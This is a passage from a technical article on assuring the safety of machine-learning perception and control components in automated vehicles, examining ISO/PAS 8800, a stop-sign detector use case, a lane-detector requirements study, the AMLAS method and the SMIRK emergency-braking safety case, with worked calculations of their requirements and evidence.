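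Clause 11 applies the search for causes to the training and test data. In a dataset safety analysis, developers look for gaps and defects in the data, trace their causes and consequences, and choose countermeasures. Mickle and Nelson add that the analysis must supply metrics for judging whether the countermeasures work. Suppose a team collects all its images in summer. The insufficiency is a lack of snow-covered signs, and as a consequence the car may fail to stop at a junction in winter. The countermeasure is to record more images in winter, and the metric could be the miss rate on snow-covered signs not used in training.

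Clause 13 extends the analysis to the whole AI system. Ansys lists fault trees, failure modes and effects analysis, and STPA among the suitable techniques. Developers use STPA to find control commands that would be unsafe in a given situation. A separate part of the clause covers the analysis of test results, so developers search both forward from possible weaknesses and backward from failures, the two directions Burton describes.

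Clause 14 covers the time after release, when a new kind of road sign can invalidate a previously sound assurance argument. Developers collect data from vehicles on the road, re-evaluate the risk and periodically re-examine the argument. If they retrain the model, ISO expects them to validate and approve it again before deploying it.

The specification combines numerical targets with qualitative ones because numerical targets alone are often impossible to verify. In an example that Mickle and Nelson reproduce, the probability that a detector misses a nearby pedestrian twice in a row must stay below one in a million per hour. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence from driving alone would take about 3 million hours without such an event, or more than 340 years for one car driving day and night. The example therefore also requires the data to contain sufficiently diverse pedestrians. Diversity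 makes a low miss rate more plausible, but nobody can convert it into a number of misses per hour.

### The example argument and the revision

Annex B of the specification contains a 14-page example assurance argument. In the August 2024 draft, ISO calls it a pattern for supervised machine learning, in which models learn from labelled examples. The pattern's assumptions, strategies and pieces of evidence are numbered, and the annex shows how to add support for one of each at "assurance claim points". The individual claims are not freely available, because ISO sells the 172-page Publicly Available Specification (PAS) for 227 Swiss francs and the free preview shows only the annex's headings.

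On 7 October 2026 ISO registered two projects that would turn the specification into a series of full International Standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements that do not depend on the type of AI, and later parts will refine them for particular methods such as machine learning. Work also began in June on DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), a planned technical report. ISO 21448, one of the two standards that the specification builds on, is also being revised, and ISO lists its next edition as *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*. A team that starts a project now may have to map its safety argument onto new clauses before the car reaches the market.

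Language models in vehicles are one reason to expect the content of ISO/PAS 8800 to change. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for such models. It notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, the problem of making a model pursue what people want. A stop-sign detector doesn't raise this problem, and the specification suits it well.

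### From the vehicle to the detector

Hawkins first describes the vehicle system that contains the detector. A camera supplies video frames, and pre-processing evens out the light, removes noise and resizes the images. The detector draws a box around each object and assigns it a type of sign. A database then combines these results with information from other channels and tracks each object. A decision component uses the database to control the car.

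The input space has a semantic and a syntactic part. The semantic part describes what the detector may encounter, such as roads, weather and light, and follows the structure of a standard for operational design domains. The syntactic part describes the data, such as image size and resolution. Both parts grow more detailed as the team learns what affects the detector. The pre-processing can reject an image that is too dark, too noisy or from a damaged camera, so that the detector never has to handle it. The car must still respond when an image is rejected, and Hawkins suggests that a rejection could trigger a safe state at vehicle level.

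The requirements begin with a limit on the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins assigns this limit to a vehicle-level analysis and gives no figure for it, so the use case leaves out the step that *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* found missing from the specification. From the limit, the frame rate, the car's braking and the way the decision component works, he derives three example requirements for the detector:

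- **SR1:** The detector finds stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95 per cent of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** Where there is no stop sign, the detector does not report one, "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- **SR3:** The detector places each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

SR2 guards against needless stops, and SR3 matters at complicated junctions, where a sign in the wrong place may seem to apply to the wrong road. Hawkins presumably means SR2 to require that at least 99 per cent of the frames without a stop sign be free of false reports, but the wording could also mean that the detector may report a false sign up to 99 per cent of the time.

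The 80-metre distance implies a maximum speed. With a one-second delay and gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared (neither figure is from Hawkins), a car travelling at up to about 69 km/h can stop within 80 metres. On a faster road, the same detector could meet SR1 and still report the sign too late for a gentle stop.

### What 95 per cent of frames means

SR1 limits missed frames, whereas the vehicle-level limit concerns missed signs. The relation between them depends on whether misses cluster, and a simple calculation, which is not part of the use case, shows how much. Suppose the car receives ten frames of a sign and the detector misses each frame with a probability of 5 per cent. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing all ten is

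$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13},$$

or about one in 10 trillion. If the misses are fully correlated, the detector either sees the sign in all ten frames or in none, and it misses the whole sign 5 per cent of the time.

A car that meets 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles would miss practically none in the independent case and 25 in the correlated case, yet both detectors satisfy SR1. Real detectors fall in between, but successive frames show the same sign in much the same light, so independence is a poor assumption. If even one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the detector never recognises it, this car will miss one sign every 2,000 miles, however well the detector performs on the others.

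SR1 would be more useful if it limited consecutive misses, as the pedestrian example from Mickle and Nelson does. Hawkins leaves the architect to specify how many times the car needs to detect each sign, and that number would be a natural starting point for the limit.

The effect of false detections also depends on whether they cluster. At 30 frames a second, an error rate of 1 per cent allows 1,080 false reports an hour. If the decision component waits for three reports in a row, independent errors will cause it to accept a false stop sign about once in nine hours. An advertising board that the detector mistakes for a stop sign in every frame will cause the same error each time the car passes.

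### One score for three requirements

A machine-learning team cannot train a detector directly to meet a requirement such as "1.2 metres from the true position", because the detector's output is a box in an image. Hawkins therefore translates the three safety requirements into two model requirements. MLR1 requires a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop-sign detection, and MLR2 requires the same score across a list of conditions.

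To calculate average precision, developers lower the confidence threshold step by step, so that the detector reports more and more signs. At each step they record recall $r$, the share of real signs it finds, and precision $p$, the share of its reports that are correct. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve:

$$AP = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

The mAP is the mean of the average precision over several classes. A detection counts as correct only if the predicted box overlaps the true one enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

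Hawkins wants the single score to combine missed signs, false signs and position. He cautions that this requires understanding how the score reflects each of them, and that the team has to justify the threshold of 0.90 against SR1 to SR3. That threshold would be hard to justify, because a detector can pass MLR1 while missing twice as many signs as SR1 allows. If it finds 90 per cent of stop signs with no false reports, but never finds the other 10 per cent at any confidence threshold, its average precision is exactly 0.90.

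Averaging over classes can also hide poor performance on stop signs. If a detector scores 0.92 on 42 classes of sign and 0.10 on stop signs, its mean over the 43 classes is still just above 0.90. MLR1 refers to stop signs, so a careful team would calculate the stop-sign score separately. A miss at 75 metres also counts the same in the score as a miss at 15 metres, where the car has almost no time to brake.

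Position is the least certain part of the translation. If the car estimates the distance to a sign from the size of its box, an error of 1.2 metres at 80 metres corresponds to a box about 1.5 per cent too small in each direction, which gives an IoU of 0.97. At 10 metres, the same error gives an IoU of about 0.8, so one fixed overlap threshold cannot be right at every distance. An IoU of 0.5, a common threshold for counting a detection as correct, would allow the car to place a sign at 113 metres when it is at 80. Maps, other sensors and tracking over time can correct such an error, but then SR3 depends on them as well as on the detector. Hawkins asks the team to check how box overlap relates to distance error by calculating distances from the video images.

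### The list of conditions

MLR2 applies to the following conditions, which Hawkins describes as a simplified list:

| Condition | Levels | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Hidden part of the sign | None, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe | 3 |

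The team chooses the conditions by examining the operating environment and finding out what the model is sensitive to, using simulation, altered images or laboratory studies. The list omits snow, dirt on the lens and motion blur. A real project would need to add them or explain why they do not matter.

Even this short list gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 if the team wants each one for all 43 classes of sign in its dataset. The dataset has about 52,000 images, so it cannot contain one of each. Hawkins asks only for "viable" combinations, but excluding all glare in the dark would still leave 1,296 combinations, or 55,728 across all the classes. It would also exclude real glare, since other cars' headlights can cause it at night.

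Testing needs many more images. To show at 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses no more than 5 per cent of stop signs in one combination, a team needs 59 independent images without a miss. All 1,728 combinations would need about 102,000 images of stop signs alone. Teams would instead test only selected combinations, and the safety argument would then depend on the reasons for the selection.

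### German images for British roads

The data requirements translate MLR1 and MLR2 once more, this time into properties of the images. Hawkins groups them under relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The table adds a doubt that remains after each check in the use case:

| Requirement | How the use case meets it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: Images represent those from the car's camera | A different camera with comparable performance and identical resolution | Height and angle of the camera |
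| DR2: All signs occur on UK roads | Removal of German signs that do not apply in the UK | British signs that the German images lack |
| DR3: Each box contains the entire sign, even if something hides part of it | Training for the people who label the images, and random checks | Guesswork about the hidden part |
| DR4: Equal numbers of samples for every sign in the UK regulations | One merged class for wildlife warnings, and fewer speed-limit signs | Differences within the merged class |
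| DR5: Samples of every viable combination of conditions | Artificial rain, fog and glare | Realism of the artificial images |

All the images come from roads in Germany. Removing irrelevant German signs satisfies the wording of DR2, but it does not add the British signs that Germany does not use. DR4 refers to every sign in the British regulations, which define far more than 43. The dataset therefore cannot support a claim about British signs in general.

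The case is better for stop signs. Both countries use a red octagon with the word "STOP", so German images should teach the model the right shape. The surroundings differ more. Britain drives on the left, so signs usually stand on the other side of the road, and British junctions, hedges and advertising boards may cause different false detections. A test on British roads would be more convincing than any comparison of cameras. Even a test on 59 randomly chosen British stop signs, with one image of each, would rule out a miss rate above 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence if the model missed none.

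The team also found too few images with heavy rain and added artificial ones. It used simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and randomly checked the results. The artificial images could themselves be a root cause of errors. If the generated rain has a characteristic texture, the model may learn to handle that texture and still fail in real rain. If the test images contain the same kind of generated rain, the test will not reveal the problem.

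The split between development and test data raises a similar concern. The team sets aside 20 per cent of the images in each class for internal testing. If two frames of the same physical sign fall on opposite sides of the split, the model is in effect tested on an image it was trained on. Splitting the data by location would prevent this by keeping all images of one sign together.

### Choosing the model

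The team uses YOLO ("you only look once"), a common type of object detector. Instead of training a network from scratch, the team further trains one that an autonomous truck had used for perception, which saves time and computing power. Hawkins justifies this by the similarity of the driving scenes. A truck's camera usually sits higher than a car's, so a comparison against a model trained from scratch would strengthen the argument.

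Detectors of this type are known to generalise poorly to open environments. To counter this, the team trains on blended pairs of images (mix-up) and varies the learning rate on a schedule. A development log records each choice, the reason for it and the improvement that followed. This record is the closest the use case comes to measuring a countermeasure's effect on the cause of error it targets, but an improved score does not show that the model copes better with unfamiliar scenes.

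The team trains many candidate models and keeps those that satisfy MLR1 and MLR2 on the internal test data. From these it selects a Pareto optimal model, one that no other candidate beats on both missed signs and false signs. Several models can be Pareto optimal, so someone has to decide how many false signs are as bad as one missed sign. Hawkins says the decision should consider how each error would affect the vehicle.

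Picking the best of many candidates also makes the internal result look better than it is, because some models will have done well on those images by luck. To guard against this in the use case, people outside the development team create a separate verification dataset. They add images at the extremes of each condition and images with combinations of conditions that are hard for human drivers or have caused problems for earlier automated vehicles, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

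### The haze test and the report to the vehicle team

Fog is particularly difficult for the camera in the use case, so Hawkins wants evidence that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The team adds increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images and uses DeepCert, a method that combines tests with formal verification, to find the haze level at which the model stops meeting its requirement. The selected model keeps an mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5.

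This measures the model, but comparing the model with a human driver would require people to look for signs in the same images. To check the model against MLR2, which lists fog as none, low, medium or high, the team would also have to establish which level a haze of 0.5 corresponds to.

If 0.5 means that haze removes half of the sign's contrast, it can be roughly converted into a visibility distance, though this conversion is again not from the use case. In real fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance, and meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5 per cent remains. Half the contrast at 80 metres then corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres, which is fairly light fog. When visibility drops to 100 metres, the sign keeps half its contrast only up to about 23 metres. A car travelling at about 33 km/h can stop within that distance, with the same delay and braking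 as before. On these assumptions, a result of 0.5 would support driving at normal urban speed in light fog, or at little more than 30 km/h when visibility is 100 metres.

The vehicle team needs this kind of information. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must tell the vehicle team when the AI system does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them only in part of the input space. One required document lists the known insufficiencies and the parts of the input space they affect. The vehicle team can then add a sensor, lower the speed, or exclude some conditions from the ODD. Hawkins gives the example of renegotiating the requirements so that the system has to operate only up to a certain level of fog.

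If the vehicle team excludes thick fog, the car has to recognise it and respond safely, which may require another AI component with its own evidence.

### The argument and the causes it covers

Hawkins builds the assurance argument in five fragments, one for each stage of the work:

1. Safety requirements: the vehicle context, the input space and SR1 to SR3.
2. Requirements for the model: MLR1 and MLR2, with the reasons for their thresholds.
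3. Data: DR1 to DR5, the datasets and the results of checking them.
4. Model: the development log, the internal tests and the reasons for the selection.
5. Verification: the independent dataset and the haze test.

The order closely resembles that of AMLAS, a York method. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) describes AMLAS in full. This order lets a reader follow a requirement from the vehicle down to an image, but finding the countermeasure for a particular cause of error takes more work because the causes are spread over the stages.

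In the use case, the team explicitly counters several causes of error. Checks on the images guard against an unsuitable camera, irrelevant signs, wrong labels, scarce classes and missing weather conditions. The training techniques guard against poor generalisation, and rejecting bad images guards against a dazzled or damaged camera. For most of these measures, Hawkins describes what the team did but does not report how many errors it prevented.

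Other causes fall outside the example. Hawkins assumes that separate work deals with hardware failures and with programming faults in the computer that runs the model. He does not describe comparing the development computers with the one in the car, or validating the detector in the complete vehicle. The use case ends before the car goes into service, so it does not cover new sign designs or ageing cameras. It also includes no countermeasure against sabotage. Mickle and Nelson mention a defaced stop sign as a consideration when deriving requirements, although cybersecurity itself is outside the specification.

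Hawkins names trees and advertising boards as objects the detector might mistake for stop signs, but none of the five data requirements calls for images of them. A team could meet all five requirements while training and testing its model with hardly any lookalikes, and would then learn little about whether it meets SR2.

Hawkins says the use case illustrates a single iteration and does not address every requirement of the specification. In a real project, the team would revisit the data, the design or the vehicle requirements after the haze result, and could have to do so again after any other test.

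### Tracing the requirements for a lane detector

The weakest step in the stop-sign case is translating safety requirements into a score for the model. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines this step for a system that keeps a car in its lane on a US highway at 31 metres per second (about 112 km/h). A model finds the lane markings, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers.

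The team found that a conventional requirement, such as "when lane markings are visible, the detector shall output their positions", is not enough for a learned component. Its own format adds the metric, the threshold, the number of successive inputs, the permitted probability of failure, the confidence in that figure, and the part of the ODD in which the requirement applies. The main requirements are:

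| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | No sideways error above 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row; no bridging of missing detections for more than 0.94 seconds |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889; recall above 0.910; precision above 0.995; mean squared position error below 0.66 metres |

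This set, unlike the single mAP score, separates missed markings from false ones and limits how long errors may last. Each link between levels refers to a written justification, so a reviewer can check the steps one by one, though some of the steps are weak.

The accuracy threshold is an example. Shahbeigi and colleagues want the probability of 143 failures in a row to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They assume that the failure probability grows by 5 per cent with every frame, and they obtain a maximum error rate of 2.7 per cent. One can reproduce this figure by multiplying 143 probabilities, each 5 per cent larger than the one before. From about the 75th frame, however, these "probabilities" exceed 1, which is impossible. Recalculating the limit under other assumptions gives very different results:

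| Assumption about the 143 frames | Permitted error rate per frame |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 86% |
| Growth of 5% per frame, stopping at certainty | About 24% |
| Growth of 5% per frame without a stop, as in the case study | 2.7% |
| Fully correlated errors | 0.00000006% |

The final accuracy figure is 0.889, which allows an error rate of 11.1 per cent. The case study justifies the difference from 2.7 per cent by citing architectural mitigations and offline validation, but does not calculate how much either contributes. As with the ten frames of a stop sign, their contributions depend far more on how errors cluster than on the model's accuracy, and the team would have to measure the clustering on real drives.

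The recall and precision thresholds, which the team derives partly from the limit of 2.7 per cent on all errors, have a similar problem. On a highway where almost every frame contains lane markings, a detector that only just met both thresholds would be wrong in about 9.4 per cent of cases. It would pass all three classification requirements with an error rate more than three times the 2.7 per cent limit. The position requirement has the wrong unit, since a squared error is in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the 0.66 metres the perception requirement allows.

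To handle varying conditions, the team in the case study divides the ODD into partial operational domains, such as a highway in sunshine or the same highway in rain. It starts with one, derives requirements for it, and adds others until they cover everything that affects the model. It leaves out attributes that do not, perhaps the air temperature, and records the omission. For the stop-sign detector, this would be more practical than collecting 1,728 combinations, but it works only if the engineers correctly judge which attributes matter. The team expects to discover relevant attributes as it works and to revise the requirements when it does.

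The study is a specification exercise and does not test a trained model against the thresholds, but it treats systematic failures more strictly than the stop-sign case does. Shahbeigi and colleagues argue that a blind spot or a gap in the data can make a model fail every time on certain inputs, so no probability target can cover such failures. Developers have to eliminate them, and any failure that they can reproduce in validation invalidates the earlier assumptions and reopens the safety process. Under that rule, if the detector missed a faded stop sign in every frame, the team could not count the misses towards the permitted 5 per cent and would have to find out why they occurred.

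## Emergency braking for pedestrians and the argument by development stage

The argument for the stop-sign detector follows the stages of development, which is the main alternative to arguing cause by cause. The developers argue that they did each stage adequately, from writing the requirements to installing the model, and that the finished component meets its requirements. They don't have to list every way the model could go wrong, but they must say what counts as adequate at each stage. A team can also work carefully throughout and still produce a detector with a dangerous weakness.

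AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building such an argument. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Paterson and colleagues give the current version, which differs mainly in its last stage.

### The six stages of AMLAS

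Each stage comes with a GSN template for its part of the argument, and the developers fill in the details of their own component:

| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the system places on it, in the defined environment | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component's role |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements for the model express those safety requirements correctly | Expert review, or simulation of a system that meets them |
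| 3. Data | The data are good enough for developing and verifying the model | Reasons for the data requirements; checks of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance |
| 4. Learning | The team developed the model adequately | Development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on data its developers have not seen | Independent tests and, where feasible, mathematical proof |
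| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its safety requirements in the real system | Checks of hardware and software; integration tests; monitoring |

The first row contains the argument's top claim, which rests on an explicit assumption that the system's safety engineers have given the component the right requirements. If they overlooked a hazard, the developers could complete all six stages and still have an unsafe component.

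Verification carries more weight in the argument than data or learning. In the GSN templates, verification supports the claim that the model meets its requirements, while the data and learning arguments are attached at the side as reasons for confidence. Hawkins and colleagues point out that data alone cannot guarantee such a model. Good data only make one possible, so they cannot make up for a failed test.

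The verification data must stay hidden from the developers. A developer who sees an image the model failed on can adjust the model until it passes that image without fixing the general weakness that caused the failure. As in the stop-sign case, the verification team deliberately adds difficult conditions. If the model fails, the developers return to an earlier stage, often to collect more data or revise the requirements.

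### A braking system for an empty road

SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians, built by the research institute RISE and several Swedish companies. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, along with the code and data. They believe the safety case is the first full application of AMLAS by people who did not invent the method. SMIRK runs only in a commercial driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

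The operational design domain was kept very narrow so that the safety case could be finished. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields. The weather is clear, the sun is overhead, and there is no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

SMIRK decides whether to brake in several steps:

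1. The radar reports an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
2. A small version of YOLO, the type of detector in the stop-sign case, looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. A set of simple rules discards physically impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
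5. If the detection survives these checks, the car brakes at full power.

The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar input. SMIRK then discards the detection and leaves the braking to the driver. It also ignores that object in all later images.

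This response works better against "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian, than against SMIRK's other hazard, a missed pedestrian. The check exists to prevent ghost braking, but each time it wrongly rejects a pedestrian, it turns a correct detection into a miss. The developers rated ghost braking as severe and almost impossible for the driver to control. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake.

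### Eight people and five shapes

The simulator's catalogue offers eight suitable human figures. The team recorded each of them in 616 scenarios, crossing the road at different speeds, angles and distances or walking along it. It also recorded five geometric shapes, which stand in for objects that should not make the car brake. It then divided the figures and shapes among three data sets:

| Data set | Pedestrians | Shapes |
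|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, man in business clothes, woman in business-casual clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This is a demanding test, because the detector never trains on the figures it later has to find. A company independent of the model's developers also led the verification. But one of SMIRK's data requirements calls for images of every type of pedestrian in the ODD. All eight figures together meet that requirement, but the three used for training do not, because they include no children or construction workers.

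Borg and colleagues checked the balance of ages and sexes across the whole dataset, in which one in eight pedestrians is a child. The data claim in AMLAS applies to each of the three sets, so a reviewer could reasonably have asked for the same check on the development data alone.

### Results against the requirements

The team took most of its numerical requirements from earlier work on pedestrian detection and adapted them to SMIRK. The table compares four of them with the results on the verification data:

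| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With run-time check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK easily met two further requirements. Its largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50, and its slowest response to an image took 51.6 milliseconds, about half the time available at ten images a second.

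The first row understates the detector's performance because Borg and colleagues divide by all images within 80 metres, and almost 4 per cent of these contain no pedestrian. Even a perfect detector could therefore score at most 96.3 per cent. Among images that contain a pedestrian, the detector alone found 99.9 per cent, and 98.0 per cent remained after the run-time check.

The detector alone exceeds the limit on false detections. The team had set the detector's confidence threshold to produce a false detection rate of 0.1 per cent on the development data, but the rate was twice as high on the verification data and four times as high on the internal test data. The run-time check solves this problem by rejecting every cube and pyramid.

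But the check also makes SMIRK fail the last requirement in the table. As written, the requirement allows at most 1 per cent of five-image sequences to contain more than one miss, and SMIRK's rate is 2.3 per cent. The results in the safety case apply a limit of 3 per cent instead, and Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. If the misses were independent, only about 0.4 per cent of the sequences would contain two or more, so the misses clearly cluster.

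Within 80 metres, the check removed 307 false detections and added 2,762 missed pedestrians, or nine misses for every false detection removed. About half of the original false detections were real children whom the detector had found, but with a box that overlapped the correct one by less than the required half. Borg and colleagues note that braking for such a child would be right. The trade-off may still be acceptable, because drivers can compensate for a missed pedestrian more easily than for ghost braking, but the safety case would have to show this with figures for how often drivers compensate in each case.

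### Which pedestrians the system misses

The results by subgroup show where the additional misses occurred. The percentages below refer to images with a pedestrian at any distance, including those beyond 80 metres:

| Subgroup | Missed by the detector | Missed with run-time check |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 54 (0.08%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Women | 74 (0.11%) | 87 (0.13%) |
| Children | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
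| Running | 716 (1.3%) | 1,882 (3.3%) |
| Walking | 3,538 (2.4%) | 5,134 (3.5%) |
| At the edge of the image | 165 (16%) | 226 (22%) |

Each of the first three rows describes a single pedestrian figure. "Men" means the construction worker, "women" means one woman in business clothes, and "children" means one boy in jeans and a sweatshirt. The results therefore cannot show whether SMIRK works equally well for men and women.

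The boy is hard to detect mainly at a distance, where he covers only a few pixels. With the check, SMIRK missed him in 0.6 per cent of images within the range of the requirements and in 24 per cent of images beyond 80 metres, which is outside that range. Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome group but show that SMIRK meets the main limits for them.

They did not repeat this calculation for the construction worker, although he is the greater problem at short range. Their data imply that at least 2,591 of the 2,600 images in which SMIRK missed him were taken within 50 metres. The three figures performed the same scenarios, so he should appear in about a third of the 87,000 pedestrian images within that distance. On that basis, SMIRK missed him in about 9 per cent of his images, more than the permitted 7 per cent. SMIRK's robustness requirements include identifying pedestrians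 regardless of their appearance.

The run-time check caused nearly all of these misses. The autoencoder was trained on three people in ordinary clothes, so the worker's clothing may have been too different from the training data, but nobody tested this explanation. A simple test would be to repeat the same scenes with the worker in a business suit.

### Tests of the complete system

The team also tested SMIRK as a whole in the simulator. Combining all the chosen positions, speeds, angles and pedestrian figures would have produced 2,430 scenarios. The team selected 25 that cover every pair of values, such as a child and a fast car, but not every combination of three or more. It then repeated the 25 scenarios with small random changes and ran similar tests with shapes instead of pedestrians.

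SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. In all 25 original scenarios, it began braking at the first opportunity, and it avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second (58 km/h). The test still counted as a pass, because the requirement is that the car starts to brake, and no system could have done much in the time available.

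The construction worker appeared in eight of the tests, including the repeats, and SMIRK braked for him every time. That is weak evidence against a problem at short range, because SMIRK would pass all eight almost half the time even if each test had a 9 per cent chance of a wrong rejection.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their evidence. Apart from moving clouds, the simulated scenery hardly varies, and it contains only what somebody has scripted. The detector has therefore been exposed to very few of the things it might mistake for a person on a real road. All pedestrians share one radar signature and all shapes share another, and more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the system tests. The team expects the requirements to carry over to a real car but did not study this systematically. The data and deployment stages would need the most new work.

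### Errors that remain after training

Under AMLAS, a model that passes verification may still make errors. In the 2021 version, the developers predict these errors from the test results and record them in an erroneous behaviour log. They then argue that the system monitors the errors while it runs and responds acceptably. For example, the system can tolerate a few images in which something hides a pedestrian. The log also covers faulty inputs, such as sensor noise.

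The developers must justify that they have identified the errors well enough, so an argument by stage also depends on a list that may be incomplete. This list contains errors rather than causes, and the developers compile it late, when they have test results to draw on.

SMIRK's log has three main entries. The detector is weaker for distant children and for pedestrians entering or leaving the camera's view. The autoencoder is unreliable for objects less than 10 metres away, so the team switched it off at that range. The log omits the rejected construction worker, although the team's own results contained the data needed to find him. The safety case uses the run-time check as evidence that SMIRK avoids ghost braking and that it monitors its errors and responds to them acceptably. The developers never treat the check as a source of missed pedestrians. An analysis that started from the question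 "Why might the car fail to brake?" would probably have identified it as one.

In the 2025 version, Paterson and colleagues replace the error log with a log of deployment assumptions. This log records the hardware, software, sensors and model inputs that the developers expected. During operation, monitors check whether the component still meets its requirements and is being used within its intended conditions. If it fails either check, the system may switch to another component or mode of operation.

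The current version also includes slower monitoring of the requirements themselves. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose use revealed a new hazard. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue. The original hazard analysis had not included this, so the team had to return to the first stage.

### Changes for reinforcement learning

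AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward for what it does. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt the method under the name AMLAS-RL. They keep the six stages and change what some of them produce:

- **Requirements:** These overlap more with the requirements for the whole system, because the model often controls the system directly and a single action is hard to judge as safe or unsafe.
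- **Data:** The developers write plans for training and internal testing, and an independent team writes one for verification. These plans replace the three data sets, since the model generates its own experience as it acts.
- **Learning:** The development log includes the reward function, because a model may find a way to earn a high reward through unwanted behaviour.
- **Deployment:** The error log covers sequences of situations and actions, since a collision may result from a decision several steps earlier.

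Imrie and colleagues use the example of a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach its goal in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10 per cent of missions. In internal tests it reached the goal in 60.2 per cent of 1,000 missions, and the developers passed it on for verification. The verification team then ran 250 missions that started close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6 per cent and the average time in unsafe zones rose from about 16 steps to 23, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the data stage.

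The targeted test did what AMLAS intends, but neither test's success rate clearly establishes a pass or a failure. Chance alone can shift the rate by about 3 percentage points either way with 1,000 missions, and by about 6 with 250. The time in unsafe zones is better evidence of a problem. The internal test has a gap on this measure, because an average of 16 steps does not show that every mission stayed below 20.

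### Wrong labels in the two structures

The argument by stage and the argument by cause are easier to compare using a single cause of error. Suppose the people who label images for a pedestrian detector skip anyone who is more than half hidden. The model learns to treat such people as background, and a car fails to brake for a woman mostly hidden behind a parked van.

| | Argument by stage | Argument by cause |
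|---|---|---|
| Place of wrong labels | The data stage, under accuracy | A row that links them to missed pedestrians |
| Typical evidence | Few mistakes in a random sample of labels | Fewer misses of half-hidden people after correction |
| What the team could overlook | Mistakes concentrated in one dangerous group | Any cause that nobody listed |

AMLAS requires the team to check labels even when no one suspects a problem. Suitable evidence includes agreement between several labellers and an expert's review of a sample. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which relabelling reduced a model's errors by 30 per cent. Three specialists first labelled the images by majority vote, then discussed their disagreements until they settled them.

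Yet a check of overall accuracy can miss errors in the labelling of half-hidden pedestrians. If 1 per cent of 100,000 labels are wrong, a random sample of 500 would contain about five mistakes, which might well satisfy the team. But if all 1,000 mistakes concern half-hidden people, and the data contain only 2,000 such people, half of that group is labelled wrongly. Verification may not reveal the problem either. If the independent team gives its labellers the same instructions, its test images will contain the same omissions, and the test will count the detector as correct when it overlooks the woman behind the van.

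An engineer arguing by cause would ask which pedestrians the wrong labels affect and whether correcting them reduces the misses. This would expose the problem if wrong labels are on the list of possible causes. In SMIRK they might not have been, because the simulator draws the label boxes automatically. But Borg and colleagues show an image in which the simulator's box is questionable. A single pixel, probably belonging to the pedestrian, appears to have made the box much too large, so a reasonable detection was counted as false. An engineer who had ruled out wrong labels because they were computer-generated would have had no reason to check the box.

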